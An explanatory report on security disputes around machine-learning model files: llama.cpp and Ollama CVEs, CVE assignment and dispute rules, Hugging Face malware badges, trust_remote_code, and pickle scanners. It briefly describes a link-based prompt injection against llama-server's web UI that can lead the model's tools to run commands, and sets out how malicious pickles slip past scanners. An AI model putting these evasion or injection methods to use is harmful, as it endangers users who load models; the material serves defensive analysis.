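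People who run llama-server have more reason to worry. An optional setting removes idle models from memory. If a request arrives at the wrong moment, one part of the server frees the model while another is still using its vocabulary. Attackers who manage to fill the freed memory with their own data can influence what the server does next. CVE-2026-43631 and CVE-2026-43632 describe this problem in different parts of the server, and both score 9.2 under the newer version of CVSS.

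The researchers got their own data into the freed memory about once in every 100 attempts, and stopped there. They write that running code would take further steps, including finding out where the program keeps things in memory. According to the public record for CVE-2026-43631, however, attackers can "execute arbitrary code". The flaw is serious, but Cyera did not demonstrate this, and a server is exposed only if its operator has turned on the idle setting.

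The maintainers have a reasonable defence for several of the closures, since the code in question no longer existed. The developers replaced the Android sample code on 17 December 2025, and Cyera submitted its advisories about the old code on 7 January 2026. The maintainers closed them the same day. However, other developers had copied the old sample into dozens of projects, and a published advisory could have warned them. The researchers also consider the replacement only a partial fix.

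CVE-2026-43627 is debatable for another reason. The faulty function doesn't check the values it receives from the program that calls it. If that program passes absurd values, its developers could be at fault, unless they let outsiders choose those values. Exploiting CVE-2026-43629 requires write access to the folder where llama.cpp keeps its saved states, and an attacker with that access may have easier ways to cause trouble.

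Closing the report about the server's idle setting is harder to defend. The flaw involves memory corruption and can be reached over a network, and the server was on the January list of covered code. The maintainers could cite their advice against using llama-server on untrusted networks, but that raises the question of the exclusion again. Tokarev and Itach don't give the maintainers' reasons, so it is unclear from their account whether the maintainers rejected the flaw, planned to fix it publicly or ran out of time.

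MITRE's silence is just as hard to interpret. It doesn't seem to have refused llama.cpp bugs on principle, since OSV's *CVE-2026-52131* (2026) shows that MITRE itself assigned a number to a crash in llama.cpp's GGUF reader, published on 1 September. That bug looks less serious than Cyera's server flaws. Its score of 7.5 is also odd, because it is based on the crash exposing secrets without affecting whether the program keeps running.

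The dispute probably influenced the policy. The maintainers closed Cyera's oldest report on 5 January 2026 and the Android reports on 7 January, and ngxson proposed the narrower scope four days later. The new list also excluded sample code like the Android wrapper. But neither side has connected the dispute to the policy, and Cyera can't have been the only company sending reports.

### Volunteers and a flood of reports

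Both versions of the policy describe the maintainers as volunteers who work "on a reasonable-effort basis" and ask other contributors to help review private reports. Someone has to read each report, reproduce the problem and decide whether it matters. AI has made reports much easier to write, but it hasn't made this review work much easier.

The stricter rules on AI are a response to that imbalance. Under the older rule, a reporter could let AI find the bug and write the report, as long as they said so and checked the result. But a maintainer couldn't easily tell whether anyone had checked. A working proof of concept is easier to judge, because the maintainer can test whether the file triggers the bug.

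Other open-source projects have the same problem. Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, wrote in April of a "seemingly unending deluge" from researchers using language models (*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, 2026). In a later message, Stanley described those projects' processes as "bursting at the seams", partly because the volunteers had to manage everything in private.

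Keeping a bug secret until it is fixed takes extra work, because the maintainers have to limit discussion to a small group, prepare the fix privately and agree on a date for announcing it. They do this to release the fix before attackers learn of the bug. Stanley doubted that this still made sense for bugs found with AI, since somebody else could find them the same way, and was tempted to stop keeping them secret.

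Valsorda (2026), who used to lead security for the Go programming language, taught new team members that they owed researchers a prompt response because researchers offered rare insight and kept it confidential. *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* goes further than the views above, arguing that both the insight and the confidentiality are worth less now that maintainers and attackers can run the same models. The difficult part is working out which results are real.

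ROI AI (2026), a participant on the same mailing list as Stanley, disputed this argument in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, calling it "careless" to make vulnerability reports public. ROI AI argued that public reports help attackers and put pressure on maintainers, who can work at their own pace when reports are private. ROI AI also reported searching public discussions for engineers who spell out vulnerabilities, and finding that their explanations show attackers how to exploit them.

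The objection is especially strong for llama.cpp because many programs include a copy of it. Once a fix is public, an attacker can study it while users wait for Ollama, LM Studio or Debian to update. llama.cpp itself can move quickly, and by Cyera's timeline it went from build 7446 to build 7492 in four days in December 2025. A fix can also be finished in one place and missing in another, as the separate ggml library shows. But if attackers can already find the bug with AI, keeping the fix private for 90 days leaves everyone exposed for longer.

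### Private reporting appears to have stopped

By July 2026, the llama.cpp maintainers seem to have chosen public reporting. *llama.cpp / GGML*, a Hugging Face post about a crash after a failed memory allocation, reports that they had disabled their private disclosure programme. According to the post, they wrote that "Emails will be ignored" and asked people to submit patches as public pull requests. The post's author planned to report the crash through huntr instead, which listed a $1,500 reward for bugs in GGML.

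This is second-hand evidence, and the best supporting evidence is weaker than it looks. On 18 July, *User prompt injection (CSRF) of the llama-server's Web UI (llama.cpp)* (Corona, 2026) described a malicious link that could send a message to the model on the user's behalf. If the user had enabled tools and allowed them to run without confirmation, the message could lead to commands running on the user's computer. Corona reported the problem as a public issue "as requested in the project's security instructions".

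That would fit either a ban on private reports or the January policy, which excludes the server's web interface and sends such problems to the public issue tracker. In a discussion on the day the policy changed, ngxson wrote that a planned connection between that interface and local tools was "intended to be used only on private deployment". Corona's attack works through a link the user opens, so keeping the server private wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

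The llama.cpp maintainers therefore most likely no longer accept private reports and want fixes instead of descriptions. It is less clear whether they kept the list of covered code. If they did, the list has lost much of its practical effect, because its main function was to decide which bugs deserved private handling. A memory bug in the GGUF parser would now go through the same public process as a layout bug in the web interface.

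llama.cpp would not be the only project to reduce secrecy. curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, still takes serious reports privately, but curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* lets people report anything below "high" severity in public and asks them not to paste in long AI-generated explanations. Linux changed its rules in late November 2026. Rudra (2026), in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, reports that bugs found by AI now go through a public process with no period of secrecy, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*, dates the new guide to Linux 7.4. Both projects make the process depend on the bug's severity or how somebody found it. The rule attributed to llama.cpp makes no such distinction, so it would apply equally to a flaw that a researcher had spent months finding by hand.

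Asking for a patch also changes who can usefully report a bug. A researcher who understands the parser can often fix it with a few lines, which helps a tired volunteer more than another description of the problem. But a user whose computer crashes on a suspicious file may not know how to write a patch. The maintainers also still have to review every patch. At the end of November, Debian's status page for llama.cpp included three vulnerabilities with fixes the maintainers had not yet accepted, and two whose public reports had closed automatically because nobody had responded.

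## Whether a crash caused by a crafted model deserves a CVE

A bug can still get a CVE after maintainers close the report. llama.cpp's maintainers closed several of Cyera's reports, and VulnCheck later assigned CVEs to the flaws. Scanners and Linux distributions work from CVE lists, so the people who assign CVEs strongly influence which bugs users hear about. They follow the CVE Program's rules and consider a project's own security policy as only one factor.

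### Who decides

The CVE Program updated its rules for CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) in August 2026. A CNA must determine that a bug is a vulnerability before assigning it a CVE ID, and the CNA best placed to judge the product, often its maker, gets the first opportunity to do so.

A maker's opinion carries more weight when the maker admits a flaw than when it denies one. Other CNAs should agree if a maker determines that its product has a vulnerability, but no matching rule applies if the maker finds none.

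If a maker that is also a CNA refuses to assign a CVE number to a public bug, or doesn't respond within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs. If the Root determines that the bug is a vulnerability, it must direct another CNA to assign a number. The same applies if the maker has announced in advance that it won't number such bugs. A policy that excludes untrusted models therefore can't, by itself, keep a published bug off the CVE list.

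The procedure favours the maker more when a bug is still secret. If the maker sees no vulnerability, anyone who wants a CVE number has to open a formal dispute. Another CNA may assign one without a dispute only if the maker accepts that the vulnerability exists but chooses not to number it. This gives a frustrated researcher a reason to publish early, since publication leads to an independent decision.

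Many open-source projects aren't CNAs. A researcher can then ask a security company that is one for a CVE number, and that company should make a reasonable effort to notify the maintainers. As a fallback, MITRE accepts a request from the researcher if the maintainers won't request a number or can't be reached, provided that the claim is valid and the bug doesn't already have a number.

In January 2026 the CVE Board (2026), which governs the programme, discussed an anonymised case. A maker's CNA initially saw no vulnerability, and a second CNA opened a dispute on the researcher's behalf and eventually published the record. According to the minutes, the 72-hour expectation for assigning a number starts only once somebody has determined that a vulnerability exists. On that reading, a maker that takes months to decide may not miss any deadline.

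### How much a maker's documentation counts

The CVE Program addresses documentation most directly in its rules on settings. CNAs should treat a default setting as a vulnerability if it leads to surprising or poorly documented security behaviour, but may decide otherwise if the default is consistently well documented and widely known. They generally shouldn't treat a well-documented change by an authorised user as a vulnerability, such as turning off `weights_only` in a current version of PyTorch.

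These rules don't cover bugs in the code that reads a file, so they are only a rough guide to crafted models. But they suggest that a warning must reach people to excuse a danger. Python's warning about pickle is prominent and old. A sentence about untrusted models in a project's security policy is much easier to miss, especially for someone who uses the project's code inside another program and has never visited the project's website.

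Under another rule, if a shared loading function can be used securely, each program known to use it insecurely must get its own CVE. This applies to programs that open strangers' pickle files in PyTorch's unrestricted mode, because PyTorch also offers a restricted one.

CNAs also can't refuse a CVE number solely because the product involves AI or machine learning. TensorFlow's maintainers would instead have to argue that a SavedModel contains operations that TensorFlow executes, and this argument doesn't apply to a file of plain numbers. But deliberately malicious code is not in itself a vulnerability, so the GGUF models with hostile templates that Düzgün found would not get CVEs just for being hostile.

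If a CNA can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, it should assign a CVE number so that people can discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. It is often unclear whether a crash caused by a crafted model is a vulnerability, so the rules favor assigning it a number.

### What "disputed" means

Anyone may dispute a published CVE. Under the CVE Program's (2022) procedure, the CNA responsible for the record has three business days to acknowledge the objection and normally five more to decide. Either side can then appeal to a Root and eventually to the Council of Roots, whose decisions are final. A project may submit its security policy as evidence, but fixing a bug doesn't prove that it was a vulnerability. According to VulDB's *CNA Rules*, a second version replaced this procedure in July 2025, so the deadlines may have changed.

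If the objection succeeds, the CNA can correct the record, withdraw it or add the "disputed" tag with an explanation. The tag means that people disagree about the CVE, which remains valid. *CVE Records States and Tags*, from the podcast We Speak CVE, explains that the tag can be temporary or indefinite.

Disputes are rare, but some end with the record being withdrawn. In runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), CVE Board member Tod Beardsley counted 120 records tagged as disputed among the 40,480 numbered for 2025, or about 0.3%. CNAs had withdrawn another 18 after a dispute. For 2024, 105 records were still disputed and 82 had been withdrawn. Beardsley suggests that most records may be sound, but also that the dispute process may be too much trouble for most people. A volunteer maintainer might well ignore a doubtful CVE rather than argue about it for weeks.

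### The doubtful PyTorch crash

CVE-2025-2953 shows how little the tag can explain. VulDB, a vulnerability database that is also a CNA, assigned this ID to a crash in PyTorch 2.6.0's `torch.mkldnn_max_pool2d`, a function that shrinks an array by keeping the largest value in each small region. NVD's *CVE-2025-2953 Detail* gives a publication date of 30 March 2025 and says an exploit is public.

The description adds that the "real existence of this vulnerability is still doubted". The reason given is that PyTorch's security policy warns people about unknown models, and the record links to that part of the policy. Despite the wording, this reason has no bearing on whether PyTorch crashes.

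According to VulDB's *Dispute*, the company usually adds an objector's reasoning to an entry if the objection is reasonable, and withdraws entries that are entirely wrong. The PyTorch record doesn't identify who objected, and some CVEs are tagged as disputed from the start.

Whether the policy answers the report depends on how an attacker would reach the function. If the attack requires someone to run a stranger's model code, PyTorch's maintainers have a good case, because that code could do far worse than crash. But if a company runs its own model on pictures from the public, a visitor's picture might cause the model to call the function with bad values, and the warning about unknown models would be irrelevant. The record doesn't describe either route.

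Its severity rating assumes yet another situation, in which the attacker already has an ordinary account on the machine and nobody else has to act. Such an attacker could presumably write a short Python script to crash their own copy of PyTorch, but would gain nothing from it. Under the CVE rules, behaviour with no security impact shouldn't count as a vulnerability. This is probably a better reason for doubt than the one on record.

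CVE-2024-5480, reported through huntr, makes the stronger claim that PyTorch allows command injection. VulDB's *PyTorch up to 2.2.1 command injection* (2024) now calls the report a false positive and suggests disregarding it, but gives no reason.

Disputes about who controls the input also arise outside machine learning. JFrog's *Vulnerability or Not a Vulnerability?* (2026) recounts one over CVE-2023-42282, a critical-rated flaw that could make `ip`, a small JavaScript library, misjudge whether an internet address was public or private. The maintainer asked for the CVE to be disputed, arguing that programs would rarely pass an outsider's text to the affected functions. Users replied with examples of programs that would be exposed.

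### One 96-byte file under every policy

The policies are easier to compare on a single bug. A post on Hugging Face, *llama.cpp / GGML — Unrecoverable Process Abort via Oversized Tensor Allocation*, describes a 96-byte GGUF file that contains no weights but declares an array of 500 billion four-byte numbers, which would take up about 2 terabytes. When llama.cpp tries to allocate that much memory, the allocation fails and a built-in assertion check stops the whole program.

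The crash doesn't corrupt memory or let anyone steal data, but a program that uses llama.cpp can't catch the failure and carry on. A note-taking application with a built-in chatbot would close, and the user could lose unsaved work. A service that loads customers' models in one shared process would go down for every customer.

The table applies each project's policy to this bug, imagining an equivalent file in the project's own format where it doesn't use GGUF.

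| Policy | Is it a vulnerability? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow, current | No | The model is untrusted, and operators have to manage memory use themselves |
| TensorFlow, older version | Yes | TensorFlow should stop with a proper error when memory runs out |
| Apache Spark | No | Loading a model is equivalent to running code, at the user's risk |
| PyTorch | No | Even the restricted mode doesn't protect against denial of service |
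| Keras | Probably not | Models can run code, so users should load untrusted ones in a sandbox |
| ONNX, February 2026 draft | Probably | Resource exhaustion was a listed threat |
| ONNX, August 2026 | Probably not | Resource exhaustion is out of scope |
| ONNX Runtime | Unclear | No rule covers it, but developers have called a similar crash a vulnerability |
| llama.cpp, January 2026 | Unclear | The faulty code is on the covered list, but the model is untrusted |

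ONNX's August exclusion fits the bug less well than the table suggests. llama.cpp never gets the 2 terabytes it requests, so the request doesn't reduce the machine's free memory. The harm comes from how the program handles the refusal. An ONNX maintainer could still reasonably call this resource exhaustion, since the attack works by making the program request too much memory.

The CVE rules also leave room for judgement. CNAs shouldn't count brute-force attacks that exhaust a machine, such as a flood of requests, as vulnerabilities, but they may count a failure to use common defences against them. One small file is hardly brute force, and comparing an array's stated size with the size of the file is a common defence that ONNX already uses. A loss of availability also counts as a security impact, so a CNA could assign the bug a CVE. A close precedent is CVE-2026-52131, which MITRE assigned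 to a GGUF crash in September 2026. That crash was also an assertion that a caller could trigger, according to OSV.

The post rates the bug as medium severity and concedes that some reviewers may see the abort as intentional defensive behaviour. It proposes that llama.cpp set a maximum size or return an ordinary error, as it already does for other malformed files. Either change would help the note-taking application, whether or not anyone calls the bug a vulnerability.

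Assigning the crash a low-severity CVE would be defensible. The strongest reason to do so is that the operator of a shared service can't easily protect customers from one another if a single file stops the process. Someone trying a model at home can delete the file.

### How a severity score hides the question

Analysts calculate a CVSS score from a vector, which is a short list of ratings. One rating records whether the attack arrives over a network or needs local access. Another records whether a victim has to do something, such as open a file. Others cover damage to the secrecy and integrity of data and to the availability of the software.

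A crafted model fits several of these descriptions at once. It usually travels over the internet but takes effect in a program on the victim's computer. A person may open it by hand, or a server may load it automatically. For a crash like the one above, assuming that it is easy to cause, needs no account and stops the program completely, the formula in CVSS 3.1 gives these scores:

| | Someone has to open the file | Nobody has to act |
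|---|---|---|
| Local access | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| Network attack | 6.5 | 7.5 |

The bug and its effect are the same in all four cases, yet the rating moves from "medium" to "high". For a malicious document, analysts normally choose local access and require the victim to act. They don't always do so for model files, as these published ratings show:

| Flaw | Actual effect | Attack route in the vector | Must a victim act? | Damage in the vector | Score |
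|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CVE-2025-2953 | Crash | Local, with an account | No | Slight loss of availability | 4.8 (CVSS 4.0) |
| llama.cpp, CVE-2026-52131 | Crash | Network | No | Serious exposure of data only | 7.5 |
| TensorFlow Probability | Runs an attacker's code | Local | Yes | Serious damage of all three kinds | 7.8 |
| Ollama, CVE-2026-7482 | Leaks memory | Network | No | Serious exposure of data and loss of availability | 9.1 |

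HiddenLayer's *Deserialization of untrusted data leading to arbitrary code execution* (2024) describes the flaw in TensorFlow Probability, an add-on for statistical models. A crafted model could run an attacker's code during loading. The flaw's score is only 0.3 points higher than that of a crash in llama.cpp. The advisory lists no CVE, so a scanner that looks only for CVEs might miss the flaw.

Correcting the llama.cpp rating to show a crash instead of a data leak wouldn't change the score, because the formula gives confidentiality and availability equal weight. Treating the file as something a user opens would lower the score from 7.5 to 5.5. The TensorFlow Probability flaw's score would rise from 7.8 to 9.8 if a server loaded strangers' models automatically.

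An analyst can defend either choice, since people use the same software in both ways. But neither choice settles the maintainers' argument, because the rating for user action records only that somebody opened the file, not whether they took a foolish risk. The same value covers a person who views a photograph and a person who runs a stranger's script.

### The case for numbering these bugs

CVEs get fixes to people who don't follow a project's development. JFrog explains that when a CVE appears, scanners pick it up, developers see a warning, and their security teams ask for an update. Without a CVE, a fix may look like any other change in a long list. A company that updates llama.cpp only when its scanner finds a problem could keep running a version with a memory flaw for months after the maintainers fixed it.

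This matters especially for code that other programs copy. Under the CVE rules, products with the same faulty code share one number, so the makers of several programs can find the same fix through a single CVE. Debian's maintainer, for example, wanted each CVE to trigger an update of both llama.cpp and the separate ggml library.

People also open strangers' files all the time, because hubs exist for that purpose. A warning in a security policy doesn't stop them, and many people who click "download" in a chat application don't know which runtime it contains. It helps them to know whether their version has a known flaw, and they can learn that from a CVE even if the maintainers think users shouldn't have opened the file.

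Assigning a CVE need not mean accusing the maintainers of anything. They can have their objection added to the record, where users can read it alongside the warning. If the CVE is refused, users won't see the warning or the objection there.

### The case against

Assigning a CVE to every crash makes a project's CVE count nearly meaningless. TensorFlow went from 201 CVEs in 2021 to one in 2024, but its models could read and write files that whole time. The fixes can also mislead users, since a company that updates TensorFlow until its scanner shows no warnings is still exposed to a hostile SavedModel.

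Doubtful reports take up maintainers' time. The maintainer of `ip` archived the project because of the dispute, and leaving users with an unmaintained library may be a larger security problem than the bug. The CVE Board has discussed a growing volume of poor or unconfirmed reports, including some produced with AI. Its minutes describe CVE as "attestation based", meaning roughly that the system relies on people vouching for flaws. Members considered a separate label to show whether anyone had validated a report, since "disputed" doesn't convey that.

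A participant on the oss-sec mailing list proposed instead that the CVE programme add a separate stage for issues that deserve attention but aren't serious enough for a full CVE. This would suit the 96-byte GGUF file well, but scanners would have to support the category, and users might ignore it.

Bounties, such as huntr's $1,500 for GGML bugs, increase the number of reports. It isn't clear whether huntr would pay that much, or anything, for a clean abort like the one caused by the 96-byte file. But the search took little effort. The post describes 500 attempts, each changing one to six bytes of a small valid file. Most of the altered files led to ordinary, clearly explained errors, but one crash was enough for a report.

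A researcher can make hundreds of such attempts in the hope of a reward, while unpaid volunteers review them. JFrog reports that curl ended its bounty programme in early 2026 after a flood of plausible but mistaken AI-written submissions. But bounties also fund difficult work that researchers might not otherwise do, so it makes sense to pay more for memory corruption than for crashes. In the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026), participants asked organisations that depend on open-source software to contribute money, expertise and patches. For a crash with a simple fix, a patch probably helps the maintainers more than a CVE or a report.

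Compiler developers faced much the same argument before model files became common. A compiler translates source code into a program without running it, so a malicious source file can do harm at this stage only through a bug. LLVM, a project that produces compilers and related tools, acknowledges in one version of its security policy that a crafted C or Rust file can make its software run an attacker's code, but still treats the parts that read source files as not security-sensitive.

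LLVM's developers give two reasons: they haven't hardened this code against attack, and people who compile a stranger's project usually also run its build scripts, which can do harm much more easily. The second reason applies well to a SavedModel, because almost everyone who loads one intends to run its operations. It applies badly to a GGUF model, which has nothing like a build script apart from its chat template, so a bug in the parser may be the attacker's best opportunity.

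The point about hardening applies to any project with too few people. LLVM's developers candidly define a security issue as "what its members have signed up to maintain securely". A volunteer project can fairly decline to promise more than it can deliver, but that doesn't make its users any safer. They could still benefit from a CVE that somebody else assigned.

The objections to CVEs are therefore much stronger for formats designed to let a file run code or access other files than for GGUF or safetensors. Users of those two formats have good reason to want a CVE, so that they know when to update.

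### Ollama: a server that accepted anyone's file

Most arguments against these CVEs assume that a user chose to open an untrusted model. In CVE-2026-7482, nobody on the victim's side made that choice. Ollama runs language models on a person's own computer, but many organisations also use it as a shared server. The flaw was in Ollama's code for handling GGUF files, not in llama.cpp.

Before version 0.17.1, anyone who could reach an Ollama server could upload a GGUF file without logging in and ask the server to convert its weights to another number format. If the file declared an array larger than its data, Ollama read past the end of the data and copied whatever it found into the converted model. The attacker could then have the server send that model to a computer they controlled. The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) lists passwords for other services and other users' conversations among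 the data that could leak.

Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) puts the number of Ollama servers exposed to the internet at about 300,000. Cyera writes that Ollama accepts connections from other machines by default, but according to the CVE record and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482*, the default is to accept them only from the same computer. If the default is local-only, most operators of the exposed servers had changed a setting, and Ollama's developers could say that the operators chose the exposure.

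That would be a fair answer to a complaint about the missing login, but it doesn't excuse the memory bug. An operator who opens a server to colleagues accepts that they can upload models, but not that one of them can read everyone else's conversations. TensorFlow's usual advice would have helped only in part. A sandbox that restricted access to files would not have protected the conversations, because they were in Ollama's own memory, though blocking outgoing connections would have stopped the attacker from collecting the converted model this way.

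The fix also protects data in a way that fixing one TensorFlow crash can't. Ollama now checks that each array fits inside the file before reading it. GGUF has no operation for reading a server's memory, so after this change a crafted file could no longer use the bug to get at other people's data.

By Cyera's account, its researchers reported the flaw on 2 February 2026. On 25 February Ollama's developers shared a fix and asked the researchers to request a CVE themselves. The researchers applied to MITRE on 2 March. When they had no resolution by 26 April, they turned to Echo, another CNA, which assigned the number two days later. Cyera dates publication to 1 May, but the official record shows that Echo reserved the number on 30 April and published it on 4 May. The official dates are safer to use because Cyera's timeline also includes an entry for 29 February 2026, and 2026 is not a leap year.

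The official record therefore appeared 68 days after Ollama's developers shared the fix. The researchers had warned them on 26 February that users wouldn't know to update quickly if the release didn't identify the change as a security fix. Until the record appeared, anyone could work out from the change what it repaired, but scanners that relied on CVEs couldn't flag the flaw. There is no sign that attackers exploited it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 4 May, though such an attack might leave few traces.

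The same file would do much less harm on a single-user laptop. If the user converted it, the stray memory would end up in a model on their own disk, and a stranger could see it only if the user published that model. Changing the vector to a local file that somebody has to open would lower the score from 9.1 to 7.1, which probably still overstates the danger to that user.

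## Hub warnings and scans: what they tell a downloader

Most people rely on whatever the hub shows beside a model file to judge whether it is malicious before they download it. A CVE can't help with this because it describes a flaw in the software that opens models, not in a particular file.

Hugging Face shows downloaders much more security information than its rivals do. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* compared five hubs as of October 2025 and found documented automatic scanning only on Hugging Face. OpenMMLab, another of the five, had people review each contribution instead.

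### What appears beside a file

Hugging Face scans a repository (the folder that holds a model's files and their history) each time its owner changes it. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, each file gets a badge marking it as "ok" or "infected". A missing badge can mean that the scan is waiting, still running or has failed, so it doesn't show that the file passed. If any file is unsafe, visitors see a warning, and Hugging Face advises the owner to remove the file.

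The results come from several scanners. ClamAV, a general antivirus program, looks for known malware, and Picklescan examines pickles. Two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog, run scanners designed for model files. VirusTotal (2025), which combines the verdicts of many antivirus engines, added its results in October 2025, with a link to the full report on each file. Cisco has announced that it will scan every public file uploaded to the hub.

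For a pickle, Hugging Face also lists the Python functions and types that the file would import, and highlights any that look suspicious. Someone who knows PyTorch can learn a lot from this list. They would think it ordinary for a bird-song classifier to import only functions that build arrays, but not for it to import a function that starts other programs. Most downloaders probably can't tell the difference without the highlighting.

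In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) counted the labels that pickle files receive. They examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found 9,544 pickle-based model files in 929 of them.

| Hugging Face's label | Pickle-based files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 | 61% |
| Caution | 2,998 | 31% |
| Unsafe | 21 | 0.2% |
| No valid result | 685 | 7% |

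The researchers then inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found them harmless. Most were versions of YOLO, a popular family of models for finding objects in pictures, and used a general-purpose Python function that an attacker could also misuse. The 685 files without a result were harmless too. The label could still be right about less popular models, because every repository in the sample had more than 1,000 downloads a month, and a malicious model might well disappear before it became that popular.

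An "unsafe" label also doesn't appear to stop anyone from downloading the file. Hugging Face's documentation describes only a warning, and Qin's team evidently obtained all 21 files, since they ran several scanners on them. One repository with such a file had about 600,000 downloads a month. Hugging Face decides on removal separately, as it did in November 2026 when it disabled the five repositories with malicious GGUF models.

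### What Hugging Face promises

Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that the import check is "not 100% foolproof" and that users are responsible for checking whether a file is safe. The company maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis and doesn't audit the Python packages those imports come from. It recommends loading files only from people and organisations the user trusts. Publishers can sign their changes cryptographically, but according to the page, a signature guarantees only where a file came from.

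Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) leaves even more of the risk with the user. Downloads are "at your own risk", and the company provides its services and content "as is". It limits its liability for free services to $50, except in cases of fraud, gross negligence and similar misconduct. It may remove content it has concerns about, but it doesn't promise to find such content.

Terms like these are common, and a free hub with millions of models could hardly accept liability for every user's losses. But few people read the terms, and the badge is much easier to notice. In the survey by Digregorio and colleagues, 39 of the 53 participants said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with built-in scanners. Hugging Face accepts almost no responsibility for the files it hosts, but a downloader can easily come away thinking that it has checked the file and accepted some.

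### Agreeing to run a stranger's Python

Some models can't run on standard software. A researcher who invents a new kind of layer has to supply its Python code along with the weights, or everyone else would have to write that code themselves. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, runs such code only if the user's program turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting.

The code then has all the permissions of the user's own program, so, like a hostile pickle, it can do harm without exploiting a bug. TensorFlow's maintainers argued that a model is a program, but here the setting's name already makes clear that the model includes code and that the user has to trust whoever wrote it.

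*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* counted 36,697 repositories with custom code on Hugging Face, or 1.7% of the total. Nearly two-thirds were for generating text. One of these was DeepSeek-R1, whose release in January 2025 coincided with a surge of new repositories with custom code.

Scans of model files reveal little about this code. The study ran ClamAV, Picklescan and two other model scanners on the repositories it had collected, and none reported a problem in the Python code that would run during loading. These results aren't reassuring, because the tools mainly examine stored model files and not the Python next to them.

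The researchers also searched the code with YARA, a tool that looks for the signatures of known malware. It found matches in 2,562 of the Hugging Face repositories, but about 83% of the matches were for the signature of a 3D drawing format. Most of the other matches they describe were for signs of virtual machines. They found no clear evidence of embedded malware, so most custom code is probably not malicious.

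A user's agreement means less if they don't know what they are agreeing to. The researchers read several hundred developer discussions and found that some people thought the setting only allowed Transformers to read a model's description. Others confused it with choosing a particular version of a model. Hugging Face displays a banner about the setting, but there was no warning beside the sample code that people copy and paste from model pages. A program can also turn the setting on without asking its user, as NVIDIA's NeMo did.

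None of the five hubs isolates this code from the rest of the computer. PyTorch Hub, which loads models directly from GitHub, comes closest to asking for informed consent. It has a similar setting, `trust_repo`, and can ask the user to confirm before running code from an unfamiliar repository.

### How a pickle scanner decides

A pickle scanner reads a file's instructions without running them. It checks each function the file names against a list of dangerous functions, a list of approved ones, or both. PyTorch's restricted reader makes a similar check, but it refuses to load anything that isn't approved. A scanner only labels the file, and the user can still open it with software that runs every instruction.

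As with TensorFlow's operations, a list of dangerous names is never complete. *PickleBall* (2025) showed this with a test file that wrote to a location the attacker chose. The scanner ModelScan listed Python's usual function for writing files as dangerous, but not the less common one that the test file used.

*The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 133 functions that an attacker could misuse. Even the best of the four scanners it tested, Protect AI's online service, missed 89% of the attacks. That service is one of the scanners on Hugging Face.

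The dangerous function's name can also be missing from the file. On its page about pickle scanning, Hugging Face reasons that a malicious file always leaves "a trace" of the dangerous import, so reading the instructions should catch it. Qin's team built two files in which the function's name never appeared as an ordinary import. ModelScan passed both. Picklescan flagged them, but only because they used a part of Python it didn't recognize, and it didn't identify what they would do.

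A list of approved functions has the opposite weakness, because harmless models use an enormous variety of functions. Nor can a scanner judge a file by function names alone. The function that got the YOLO files flagged looks up part of an object, which a model may need to do while it is being rebuilt, but an attacker can use the same function to get hold of something dangerous. To distinguish the two, a scanner has to follow what happens to the result, as Qin's scanner does with the help of a language model.

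### Files that scanners and PyTorch read differently

To check a pickle, a scanner has to find it and read it to the end. Attackers can exploit any file that a scanner can't read but the victim's software can.

In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found at least two models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code and had evaded detection, according to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’*. The pickles were malformed, but a malformed pickle can still do harm because Python carries out its instructions in order. A harmful instruction that comes before the malformed part runs before Python reports an error.

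Ten months later, JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) disclosed three flaws in Picklescan itself. One let a malicious pickle escape detection if it had a file extension that PyTorch commonly uses, because Picklescan then mistook it for another type of file. Another involved archives with faulty checksums, which PyTorch opened anyway. The third let a file bypass the list of dangerous imports. SC Media reported that users should update to Picklescan 0.0.31, which fixed the flaws.

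All three Picklescan flaws received CVEs with a score of 9.3. A malicious pickle file doesn't get a CVE itself, but these flaws, like the one in PyTorch's `weights_only` mode, were in a safeguard against such files. The score is rather high, because Picklescan doesn't run the malicious code. The code runs only if someone trusts the scan result and opens the file in another program.

Even after the fixes, Picklescan, ModelScan and a third scanner called Fickling all failed to read seven malicious files that were packaged in unusual ways. Qin ran these tests on the latest versions available and published the results in October 2026. Other researchers had already published the seven examples.

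Digregorio's team found a similar weakness on Hugging Face. They uploaded one malicious pickle under several names. The hub's pickle scanner recognised it when the name ended in `.pkl` or `.pt`, but reported that it was "not a pickle" when the name ended in `.skops` or `.json`.

### How often scanners are wrong

Qin and colleagues tested four scanners on 959 harmless models and 92 malicious ones. The error rates below cover only the files each scanner could read.

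| Scanner | Files it could read, of 1,051 | Harmless files it flagged | Malicious files it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| Picklescan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO (the researchers' own) | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% |

Picklescan's perfect detection rate overstates its performance because it excludes the seven malicious files that Picklescan couldn't read. Its false alarms may be more frequent in this test than in ordinary use, since the researchers deliberately included files that Hugging Face had failed to scan or had wrongly called unsafe. DITTO's results come from its own developers and depended on the language model it used. With a different model, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, though these were mostly simple demonstrations rather than damaging attacks.

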